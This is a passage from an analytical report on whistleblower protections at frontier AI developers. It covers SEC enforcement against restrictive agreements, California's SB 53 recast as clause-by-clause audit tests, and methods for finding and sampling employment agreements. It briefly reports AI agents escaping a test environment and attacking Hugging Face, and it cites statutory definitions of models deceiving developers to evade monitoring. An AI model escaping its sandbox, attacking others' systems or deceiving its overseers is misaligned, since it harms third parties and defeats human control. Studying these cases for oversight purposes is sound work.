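On the day KBR settled, its chief executive, Stuart Bradie, complained that the SEC knew of no case in which the company had stopped anyone from reporting, "and that is because we have never done so" (KBR (2015)). Lawyers who advise companies have since raised similar points. Perry and Riely describe the SEC as penalizing agreements with "the mere potential to discourage whistleblowers". The law firm Pillsbury remarked that the agency acted against Foot Locker although there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors. The lawyer Sheri Adler said in Legal Dive that a case "can be, just about a documentary violation".

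When half a dozen companies use the same sentence, it is more likely that their lawyers copied it than that each company set out to gag its staff. An order under Rule 21F-17 is therefore poor evidence that a company retaliates against people. Because the companies in the table settled, no judge ruled on whether an unused clause in their agreements was an "action to impede" anyone. A company facing a $148,000 penalty has little reason to spend more than that on litigating the question. The orders are a better guide to what the SEC will charge than to what a court would uphold.

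When it announced the KBR case, the SEC said that a blanket ban has a "potential chilling effect" on people's willingness to report (SEC (2015)). The SEC's failure to find a silenced employee is weaker evidence than KBR made it sound, because a silenced employee would not contact the agency. Requiring proof of harm would make enforcement depend on reports from the people the agreement had deterred. How strongly unenforced clauses deter people is a separate empirical question, but a company needs to draft only a few sentences to comply.

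Some employees do read the boilerplate. According to JD Supra, the SEC noted that several employees and officers at SandRidge Energy, which settled in 2016, had asked the company to change its wording after the rule took effect.

Of these cases, the one against Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades using computer models, comes closest to a real safety concern. The SEC found in January 2025 that employees had recognized weaknesses in some of those models by March 2019, and that the firm did not address them until August 2023. The firm also made departing employees state that they had filed no complaint with any agency. The SEC did not show that this statement kept anyone quiet about the models, but a reviewer at an AI developer should still worry about the combination of a known flaw left unaddressed for years and an exit form that discourages outside complaints.

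TransUnion, which had reasons to be polite after just settling with its regulator, responded more positively to its penalty than KBR did. It said the SEC's engagement "reflects what good regulatory supervision can look like" (Claims Journal's *U.S. SEC Hits 7 Public Companies with Penalties for Violating Whistleblower Protections* (2024)).

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, about two months after OpenAI's exit papers became public, the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about the company's agreements in a letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and that its nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to obtain every OpenAI contract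 with a confidentiality clause and to fine the company for each improper one.

If the allegations were accurate, OpenAI's agreements contained several kinds of terms for which the SEC had already penalized other companies. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms addressed one of the allegations, but not the alleged award waivers or the consent requirement. A policy that protects reporting also does not remove a contract term that restricts it, so an employee who read both would have had to guess which one the company would follow.

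Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received the letter, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers. On August 1, 2024, he wrote to Sam Altman to ask for the agreements. This was the right request, because no one can tell from a description of a contract whether its carve-out works.

The SEC is not publicly known to have penalized OpenAI afterward. Debevoise reports that the Foot Locker settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025. If so, the SEC did not settle such a case with OpenAI in those sixteen months. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked at the agreements and found no violation, dropped the matter for other reasons, or never opened a case.

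### When a safety concern is also a securities concern

The SEC was in some ways an odd place to complain about a company whose critics worried mainly about dangerous AI. The rule protects communications about a possible securities law violation. Releasing an unsafe model is not in itself a violation, but it can become one if the company misleads investors about what it is doing.

Suppose the invented developer, while raising money, tells investors that it never launches a model until its safety team has approved the safeguards. Ruth knows that it launched a model without the team's approval, after she had shown that a simple trick defeats the safeguards. If investors would have considered this important in deciding whether to buy, she can report a possible securities violation without proving it first, and the rule protects her access to the SEC. If the company had told investors nothing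 about safeguards, she would have a much weaker argument, even though the model would be just as dangerous. If her complaint is only that the company is moving too fast, the rule almost certainly does not cover it.

The rule may still help Ruth indirectly. A clause that forbids all outside disclosure also forbids reports to the SEC, so the company has to amend it whatever her concern is. Her benefit depends on how broadly the company drafts the amendment. An exception that names only the SEC would satisfy the rule but would not help someone who wants to warn another agency about a cyberattack risk.

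KBR chose much broader wording. Its revised statement lets employees report "possible violations of federal law or regulation to any governmental agency or entity", and make other disclosures that federal whistleblower law protects, without asking permission or telling the company (SEC). Even this wording would leave Ruth exposed if she reported a catastrophic risk to the California authorities under SB 53, because SB 53 is a state law and KBR's statement mentions only federal law.

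## California's SB 53 as a set of tests for a frontier developer's agreements

SB 53 protects some reports of danger unrelated to investors. Its whistleblower chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. Like the SEC's rule, the chapter forbids certain contracts, so a reviewer can turn most of it into pass-or-fail tests for individual clauses.

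The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably out of date. Companies often keep their computing totals private, so a reviewer should ask for the training records. This section assumes that the invented developer is a large one.

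### Who is covered, and for which dangers

A *covered employee* is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

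A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
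- evade the control of its developer or user

Ruth's trick for getting the model to explain how to attack a hospital's computers may not count, because a person would carry out the attack and, for cyberattacks, the definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. If the same trick had gotten the model to give expert help with a biological weapon, her report could have qualified. One could even argue that Ruth is not a covered employee if her job is only to test what human attackers could do with the model. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that a court may have to decide.

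SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the developer promised in its plan that the safety team would approve safeguards before every launch, and then launched without that approval, Ruth could also report a violation of SB 53 itself, without having to estimate how many people the model might hurt.

### The provisions as audit tests

The clauses in the last column are invented.

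| Labor Code provision | Rule | Evidence to request | Clause or wording that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1107 | Defines covered employees and catastrophic risk | The company's list of covered employees, how it drew up the list, and the definitions in its policies | "Employee may report only risks that the Safety Committee has confirmed as catastrophic." |
| 1107.1(a) | No rule, policy or contract may prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, or retaliate for one | Contract templates, handbook, information-handling rules, investigation forms | "Employee shall not share test results outside the project team." |
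| 1107.1(b) | No contract may prevent a covered employee from making a report that section 1102.5 protects | The same documents, with every carve-out | "Employee may report catastrophic risks, but no other matter, to an agency." |
| 1107.1(c) | Covered employees may use the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline | Reporting policy and training slides | "Employees must make all reports through the Company hotline." |
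| 1107.1(d) | The company must give covered employees clear notice of their rights | Dated notices, and acknowledgments matched to the list of covered employees | A notice that names managers as the only recipients |
| 1107.1(e) | Large developers must run an anonymous internal process | The hotline vendor's contract, logs of monthly updates, board papers | "The General Counsel decides which reports reach the board." |
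| 1107.1(f) to (i) | Courts may award legal fees and order quick relief, and the company carries a heavy burden of proof | Arbitration agreements, settlements and fee terms | "Employee waives any award of legal fees." |
| 1107.1(j) | Section 1102.5 still protects everyone else | Handbook pages on who may report | "Only Safety staff may contact a public authority." |
| 1107.2 | A fall in the value of equity is not property damage | None | None, because this limits what people can report and not what a contract may contain |

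The clause about test results is easy to miss because it looks like an ordinary security measure. Section 1107.1(a) protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. That colleague may work on a different team. A developer that divides its research into sealed projects can therefore break the law with a rule against sharing between projects, even if its agreements fully exempt disclosures to government agencies.

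Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This matters little, since the federal Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. A more serious doubt, which LawAI shares, is whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. A company can remove this doubt by naming Congress in its carve-out.

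Whether a developer breaks the law can also depend on when a contract was signed. Section 1107.1(a) forbids a developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" an offending term. A confidentiality agreement that Ruth signed in 2023 was already in place when the law took effect, so the company probably breaks the law only if it enforces the agreement against a protected report. But separation agreements often include a sentence reaffirming the employee's earlier promises. If Ruth signed such a sentence in 2026 while still employed, the company would arguably have entered into the old clause again. A reviewer who tests only the new wording of a separation agreement would miss the old clause.

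A company has two options for notices. It can keep a notice posted in every workplace, give an equivalent one to each new covered employee, and repeat it periodically for remote staff. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it, so an acknowledgment rate of 97 percent falls short. That rate is reliable only if the company's list of covered employees is accurate, and a developer that has never drawn up such a list can hardly show that it notified everyone.

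The internal process has to let someone report anonymously and still receive a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. An ordinary web form doesn't allow this, because the company can't reply to an anonymous sender. The reviewer can submit an anonymous test report and see whether a reply arrives. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except that the company need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. Board papers for the past four quarters should show whether this happened.

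LawAI points out that SB 53 sets different standards for using the anonymous reporting process and for being protected from retaliation. An employee may use the process if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the process correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the chapter. SB 53 also does not expressly forbid companies to try to identify who made a report. A developer could add a sentence to its own policy that protects good-faith reports from retaliation and forbids attempts to identify the reporter.

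An employee who sues has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary order must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge may award legal fees to an employee who wins but does not have to, so the fee provision only partly relieves the fear of legal bills described earlier.

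### "Prevent" and "impede"

SB 53 forbids contracts that "prevent" a disclosure, while Rule 21F-17 forbids actions that "impede" one. Few clauses make reporting impossible, but many make it slower, more expensive or more frightening, so whether a clause is prohibited often depends on which verb applies.

| Invented clause | Does it impede? | Does it prevent? |
|---|---|---|
| "Employee waives any monetary award from a government agency." | Yes, in the SEC's view | Probably not |
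| "Employee shall give ten days' written notice before any disclosure." | Yes, in the SEC's view | Probably, for urgent or anonymous reports |
| "The Company may cancel the vested units of anyone who discloses Confidential Information." | Almost certainly | Probably, and it may also count as retaliation |

The award waiver probably complies with SB 53. California pays no awards under the chapter, so an employee who reports to the state Attorney General loses nothing by signing it. A covered employee who reported to the SEC could lose an award, but she would still be free to report.

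A company could defend the notice duty by pointing out that the employee may speak on the eleventh day. For the first ten, though, the clause prevents her from disclosing anything, and it rules out an anonymous report altogether. SB 53 gives developers themselves only 24 hours to tell the authorities about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would be odd if the same statute let a company make its engineers wait ten days. (If the clause required permission instead of notice, the answer would be easier, since an employee whose company refused could never report at all.)

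A confidentiality clause works by letting the company sue a person who talks. The word "prevents" must cover ordinary confidentiality clauses, so it also covers other terms that attach a legal penalty to a disclosure, including the threat to take away vested equity. The statute also forbids a contract that "retaliates against" a covered employee for a protected report, and a term that cancels her units because she made the report fits those words well. A general right to repurchase shares "at the Company's discretion" is much harder to fault because it does not mention disclosure. On its face it probably passes both tests, although using it to punish a report would break either law.

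A narrower reading is also reasonable. The SEC's "impede" had been in force for 14 years when the legislature wrote SB 53, but the legislature chose a form of "prevent", the verb in California's older whistleblower law. However, SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally, and the passage on temporary orders shows that the legislature was thinking about fear as well as prohibition. A reviewer does not have to settle the question. The safer course is to test every clause against "impede", whoever would receive the report, and to record separately which clauses also "prevent". The company can then see which changes the law probably requires and which would only make reporting easier.

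### Gaps, and what section 1102.5 fills

LawAI credits SB 53 with greatly widening the range of safety matters that employees can report, but calls its whistleblower provisions only a partial success. Luskin thinks the definitions will make the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers". She expects companies to litigate every qualifying phrase, which seems likely. But she overstates part of her case. She lists three kinds of critical safety incident, each involving actual harm, and leaves out the fourth, a deceptive model, which requires only increased risk. She also writes that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, whereas the statute requires reasonable cause to believe that it is. LawAI considers that standard friendly to whistleblowers.

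Uncertainty about which employees SB 53 covers matters less when reviewing a contract than when deciding a lawsuit. If the hypothetical developer gives all 4,000 employees the same confidentiality agreement, that agreement has to comply with SB 53 even if only one of them is a covered employee. The definition matters more for notices and for access to the anonymous reporting process, where a company could save itself trouble by treating only a few employees as covered. As LawAI notes, this would also weaken anonymity, because fewer people could have sent the report.

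For employees outside the definition, the main protection is section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. It applies in every industry, and an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that there has been a violation. SB 53 made this section far more useful by imposing new duties on developers. A recruiter or an accountant can now report the company for publishing a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or for failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Section 1102.5 also covers reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers but is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists for whistleblowers.

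The legislature's summary of existing law describes section 1102.5 as forbidding a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents disclosure, and does not mention contracts. SB 53 adds contracts, but only for covered employees. A standard agreement that every new hire must sign looks very much like a policy, so the accountant would have a good argument, though a less certain one than Ruth's.

According to LawAI, neither section covers contractors, although someone who has worked full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is really an employee. This is a large gap, because AI developers often hire contractors to attack models before release. Outside evaluators are also unprotected. The position of former employees is unclear, because SB 53 defines a covered employee by her current responsibilities and does not mention former staff. The 600 people who left the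 invented developer may therefore be unable to rely on the chapter when they speak about what they saw, whereas the British Act expressly includes them. LawAI also reads SB 53 as covering only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, so a developer's London staff would need the British Act in any case.

Neither section expressly protects disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

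The most difficult gap is in protection for reporting lawful dangers. Covered employees are protected only if the danger meets the definition of catastrophic risk, and neither section protects other employees who report one. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short, and so might a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. Luskin criticizes the definition for excluding lawful federal government activity, noting that atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people. An engineer with Sofia Liguori's objections to military contracts would get little help from SB 53. If her company fired her for objecting, she might still sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a claim that California judges developed separately from these statutes. Luskin believes this claim gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's thresholds.

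The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows how hard it would be to apply SB 53's threshold before an incident. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the site's systems. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have been protected. The conduct would qualify under SB 53 because the agents were carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could cause a billion dollars of damage or hurt more than 50 people. An engineer who has noticed agents misusing someone else's servers is unlikely to have estimated how much harm they could cause.

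A developer can close all of these gaps in its own contracts. SB 53 does not stop it from writing a carve-out that covers contractors and former staff, names the Office of Emergency Services and outside evaluators, and drops the casualty threshold.

### Enforcement and amendment since January 2026

No enforcement of the whistleblower chapter against a developer's contracts had become public by late November 2026. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking other parts of SB 53 when it released a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, wrote that the allegation could become the law's first test and lead to millions of dollars in fines.

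Those fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply to failures to publish, report or be honest, not to violations of the whistleblower chapter. LawAI puts the maximum state penalty for breaking California's whistleblower protections at $10,000 per violation, close to what the SEC fined most companies in 2024 for a single agreement. The threat of an employee lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than this penalty.

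California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53's whistleblower chapter. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle include a breach of SB 53 in such a claim. However, the complaint's introduction concentrates on unsafe testing and misleading assurances and does not mention employment agreements. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

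The complaint shows why a state would want employees to be free to speak to it. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If that is accurate, an engineer who knew about those incidents could have told the state far more, and SB 53 names the Attorney General as someone she may tell. The law also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, which weakens the argument that a company must block such reports to protect its secrets.

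In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill a year earlier. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes its request that the state amend the law to "expand safeguards". *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) gives two examples, monitoring models during training and evaluation and strengthening cybersecurity, neither of which would change the rules on contracts.

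SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, raised the possibility of overriding state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea that December (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Barmann reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026. A reviewer should check whether that has changed before relying on the chapter, particularly since Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in September (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

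From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report, with names removed, on the covered-employee reports that the office has reviewed. It will be the first official account of how people use the law. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, as it is with a company hotline, because it could mean that employees had few concerns or that they were reluctant to report them.

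### The federal bill and New York

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would replace the casualty threshold with a test of "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. A similar test has protected federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. Under the bill's test, Ruth could report the hospital instructions without asking who would be directing the attack. Luskin adds that the bill covers former employees and independent contractors, and specifies remedies that SB 53 leaves vague. The bill would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into arbitration, while SB 53 permits such agreements.

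The bill may be weaker than SB 53 in one respect on contract wording. It would only make a waiver of its rights unenforceable, whereas SB 53 forbids a developer from entering into the offending contract.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered the proposal as an amendment to the defense bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of a vote, because Congress almost always passes that bill. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. A reviewer can use these proposals as a guide to good drafting but can't fault a contract for not meeting them.

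New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, mainly concerns published safety plans and incident reports. The state's general whistleblower law matters more for employment agreements. LawAI describes it as covering contractors as well as employees, and as protecting reports of a significant danger to even one person, whether or not anyone has broken a law. A developer with offices in San Francisco and New York would therefore understate its New York staff's rights if it wrote its carve-out to match SB 53 alone.

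## Setting the scope and finding every agreement

A reviewer can test clauses against the SEC's rule and SB 53, but only in the documents the reviewer has. There is no public register of employment agreements, so the reviewer needs permission from someone who controls the developer's files, and then a way to check that nothing is missing.

### Who can commission a review

An independent committee of the board is usually the best choice to commission the review, because the managers who would otherwise run it may have signed the clauses themselves, as OpenAI's did. A general counsel can also commission one, but their own department probably drafted the agreements. Investors can make a review a condition of investing, and a regulator can demand documents during an investigation or as part of a settlement. Employees and journalists can review only what people give them, which may be very little.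 The Washington Post had one contract when it reported on Google's clause.

SB 53 does not require independent audits. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing it.

Pressure for outside audits now comes mainly from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum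 standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

None of the four layers mentions employment agreements. The first, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, is about monitoring models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and stopping them from hacking. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, likewise describes controls on how models behave. The companies could still cover contracts when they write their minimum standards, but the published commitments don't require it.

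An auditor can argue that the third layer justifies reading contracts. It calls for an assessment of whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Employees detect problems too, and detection is not working if Ruth is afraid to report what she finds. The company could reply that the sentence refers to technical monitoring, which is the more natural reading. The auditor should therefore settle the point in the *engagement letter*, the contract that sets out what the auditor will examine.

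Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. A developer could agree on a narrow scope with its evaluator, and customers could then mistake a favorable report for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the warning about scope is sound whoever does the audit. If an auditor tested only model monitoring and reported that "safety controls" were working, employees might well assume that someone had checked their contracts. Desai also questions the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it reviews. For the same reason, the law firm that drafted a developer's separation agreement should not review it.

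The engagement letter should give the reviewer:

- the right to search the company's systems, or to watch an employee run the search
- full lists of people and agreements before choosing which ones to read
- conversations with current and former staff without a manager present
- the right to report unfavorable findings and to name anything the company withheld
- a carve-out in the reviewer's own confidentiality agreement

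The developer will almost certainly ask the reviewer to sign an NDA, and a standard form could forbid the reviewer from telling a regulator about an illegal clause. A carve-out that allows such reports is easy to forget.

The letter also has to define the *population*, the complete set of documents the reviewer wants to draw a conclusion about. A request for "all agreements still in force" would include a lifetime nondisparagement clause from 2019 that a request for "all agreements signed since 2021" would miss. For the invented developer, the population is every document that binds current staff or anyone who left in the past five years, plus the 25 settlements. People who left earlier may have signed the same clauses, so the reviewer should say that the review did not cover their documents.

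### The document list

SEC examiners published a useful starting list of documents on October 24, 2016, in a *risk alert* (a notice that tells firms what inspectors will look for) on whistleblower rule compliance at investment advisers and broker-dealers. Proskauer's *OCIE Staff to Examine Registered Advisers Policies and Agreements* gives the four kinds named in the alert: compliance manuals, codes of ethics, employment agreements and severance agreements. The examiners were looking for terms that limit what an employee may tell the SEC or what award a former employee may collect (Dechert's *OCIE Publishes Risk Alert on Examinations of Compliance with SEC Whistleblower Rule* (2016)). They were already citing firms for deficiencies and referring cases to the SEC's enforcement staff (WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules*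 (2016)).

Those examiners could demand the documents because the firms were registered with the SEC. An AI developer normally has no such registration, so a private reviewer has only the access rights that the engagement letter grants.

The list rightly includes manuals and codes, but it omits equity documents, which OpenAI's threat depended on. An AI developer needs a longer list that includes them.

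| Document | Where it usually sits | What a simple request may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offer letters, employment contracts, confidentiality agreements | Personnel system, e-signature service | Old versions that still bind people |
| Handbook, code of ethics, compliance manual, information-handling rules | Company intranet, legal department | Pages that someone has since overwritten |
| Secrecy forms for internal investigations | Investigators' manual, security team | The whole form, because it is neither a contract nor a policy |
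| Separation agreements and releases | E-signature service, legal department | Agreements that lawyers negotiated by email |
| Settlements | Legal department, outside law firms | Cases that an insurer handled |
| Equity plan, grant agreements, holding-company papers | Equity administrator, corporate secretary | Papers of a separate legal entity |
| Tender-offer terms | Equity administrator, bank running the sale | Terms from sales that have closed |
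| Contracts at foreign subsidiaries | Local personnel files or payroll firms | Anything that differs from the American template |
| Contractor and staffing-agency terms | Purchasing system, the agency's own files | What the worker signed with the agency |
| Agreements from acquired companies | Deal files, the acquired company's old accounts | Clauses that nobody replaced after the purchase |
| Agreements with advisers and external testers | Purchasing system, legal department, research teams | Terms that a tester accepted by ticking a box |

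The *equity administrator* is an outside firm that keeps the record of who owns a private company's shares.

Agency workers are easy to overlook because they may never sign anything with the developer. They promise secrecy to the agency, which has made its own promises to the developer. A reviewer should start with the contract between the two companies, which often specifies the terms the agency must impose, and then ask for copies of what the workers signed.

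A developer that acquires a start-up usually takes over its employees' contracts and may not know what is in them. If the start-up's founders copied a nondisparagement clause from the internet in 2020, it may still bind their first engineers, even if the developer has publicly renounced such clauses.

The reviewer should ask for the payments ledger, the record of money leaving the company, because anyone who received severance very probably signed an agreement to get it.

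### Tracing old templates by date

A legal department can usually produce its current forms, but may not know exactly when it changed the earlier ones. A reviewer can reconstruct the history from signed copies:

1. Export every signed agreement of one type, with its signature date.
2. Use software to strip out names, dates and sums of money.
3. Group the agreements whose remaining text is identical.
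4. Record the first and last signature date in each group.

A group with hundreds of agreements is a *template*, a standard form the company used for many people. A text that appears only once is probably a *bespoke agreement*, negotiated or altered for one person. The reviewer can then compare the dates of the agreements with the legal department's account. At Foot Locker, this comparison would have revealed the months in which some departing employees still signed the old award waiver after the company had begun to remove it.

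Signature dates from an e-signature service are better evidence than the "last modified" date on a file, which can change when somebody re-saves it. Handbooks are harder to trace because employees rarely sign each revision. The intranet's revision history, backups and the emails announcing changes can fill most of the gaps.

### Testing whether the files are complete

A company can sincerely believe it has handed over every agreement and be wrong. The reviewer can check for missing agreements by comparing records that different people keep for different purposes. Payroll is a good place to start because mistakes about who worked at the company would cause trouble with the tax authorities.

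At the hypothetical developer, payroll lists 600 former employees, but the e-signature system holds only 571 exit packets, a gap of 29, or 4.8 percent. The reviewer should match the records person by person before relying on that figure. If ten of the packets were corrected copies for people who already had one, the 571 packets would cover only 561 people, and 39 former employees would have none.

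Suppose there are no duplicates and the ledger shows severance payments to 17 of the 29 people. Those 17 almost certainly signed something that the reviewer has not seen. The other 12 may have no agreement at all.

| What may have happened | Was severance paid? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The person signed on paper | Yes | Scans in the personnel file |
| An acquired company used its own e-signature account | Yes | That account, which may still exist |
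| Lawyers negotiated a bespoke agreement | Yes, often an unusual amount | The legal department's list of matters, outside lawyers' bills |
| The exit was part of a settlement | Perhaps, under another heading | The list of 25 settlements |
| The company offered no agreement | No | Departure checklist, the manager's emails |
| The person refused to sign | No | Exit emails, the equity administrator's record of what happened to the shares |
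| The person died while employed | No, though the family may have received a payment | Personnel file |
| Somebody deleted or withheld the packet | Either | The e-signature system's log of deletions |

The most ordinary explanation for the 12 is that they resigned without severance. Those cases need little follow-up beyond a review of their joining papers, which still apply. Refusals to sign deserve more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so a file of signed agreements would have omitted the person best placed to explain the threats in them.

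The reviewer should not assume that the 17 missing agreements resemble the other 571. Companies tend to negotiate individually with senior people and with people who are in a dispute, and both groups are more likely than most employees to know about a serious problem. Even if all 571 packets are harmless, the 17 could include the company's worst clauses.

It also helps to check the exit packets against payroll's list of 600 leavers. A packet for someone not on the list may belong to a contractor or an employee of a foreign subsidiary, in which case the payroll list is incomplete too. An accurate list will be useful if the company later has to correct a clause. One remedy Dechert describes is telling former employees who signed severance agreements that they may report to the SEC and collect awards, and the company can't do that without knowing who they are.

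Settlements need a separate check because there are so few of them. Suppose a search of the invented developer's ledger finds 15 payments that look like settlements, and all 15 are on the legal department's list of 25. That is some evidence that the list is complete.

If only 12 of the 15 settlements found in the ledger had been on the legal department's list of 25, the reviewer would have found three that the department left out, making 28 in all. There would probably be more, because the ledger search would have found only 12 of the 25 listed settlements, or 48 percent. If it found the same share of all settlements, the total would be 15 ÷ 0.48, or about 31, leaving about three that the reviewer had not found. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of animals in a forest. It assumes that a settlement missing from one record is no more likely than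 others to be missing from the second. Someone hiding a settlement would try to keep it out of both, so the true number could well be higher. The reviewer can also compare both records with the claims history held by the company's insurer.

### When the company can't or won't show a document

*Legal privilege* protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client. It does not normally cover a signed agreement, since the other side has a copy. It usually covers a lawyer's memo explaining why the company wanted a clause, and the company could lose that protection by showing the memo to an outsider. The reviewer doesn't need the memo, because the wording and dates are enough to test the clause. Some companies may suggest that their outside lawyers hire the reviewer so that privilege also covers the review. People might then answer more frankly, but the company could also keep the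 findings secret. The reviewer should disclose who hired them, who controls publication, and that the company withheld its legal advice.

Privacy is a better reason for caution. Exit files can contain medical details, accusations and pay, and British and European data-protection law restricts who may see them. The company can replace each name with a code, as long as the code is the same in every system so that records still match. It should leave the clauses, dates, job types and countries visible. The reviewer can read the files on the company's premises and take away only notes on the wording. If the company redacts the files, the reviewer should compare some redacted copies with the originals, and disclose what the company removed and whether it allowed this check.

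Some settlements include a promise to keep their terms secret. The reviewer should first ask whom the promise binds, because it may restrict only the former employee, or may exempt auditors and professional advisers. If it does prevent the company from showing the reviewer the settlement, the company can ask the former employee for consent, preferably through that person's lawyer. An unexpected request from a former employer could be alarming, so it should make clear that refusing has no consequences. The company may also be able to supply the blank form it started from, though this won't show what the parties changed. If the reviewer sees only 19 of the 25 settlements, he or she should report both numbers and draw no conclusion about the other six.

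The review is hardest when the company insists on choosing the documents, because it might pick its newest and cleanest forms, even without meaning to deceive anyone. The reviewer can ask for the full list first and select from it, using the sampling methods in the next section, or sit beside the employee who runs the search. Former employees can also supply their own copies, provided the company promises in writing not to treat this as a breach of confidentiality. A single copy whose wording matches nothing in the company's files would prove that the files are incomplete. If the company still insists on choosing, the reviewer can report any bad clauses in the documents provided, but cannot estimate how common they are in the rest.

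## Choosing which agreements to read

After listing all the agreements, a reviewer must decide how many to read. At 20 minutes each, the invented developer's 600 exit agreements would take one person 200 hours, and the confidentiality agreements of its 4,000 current staff would take more than 1,300. Reading only the templates, or only a random sample of signed copies, would save most of that time.

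| Approach | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read every template | The wording that most people signed | Changes made for one person, and old forms that someone went on using |
| Read a random sample of signed copies | Faults that affect a sizable share of people | A clause that only a few people signed |
| Read every signed copy | In principle, everything in the files | Clauses that a tired reader passes over |

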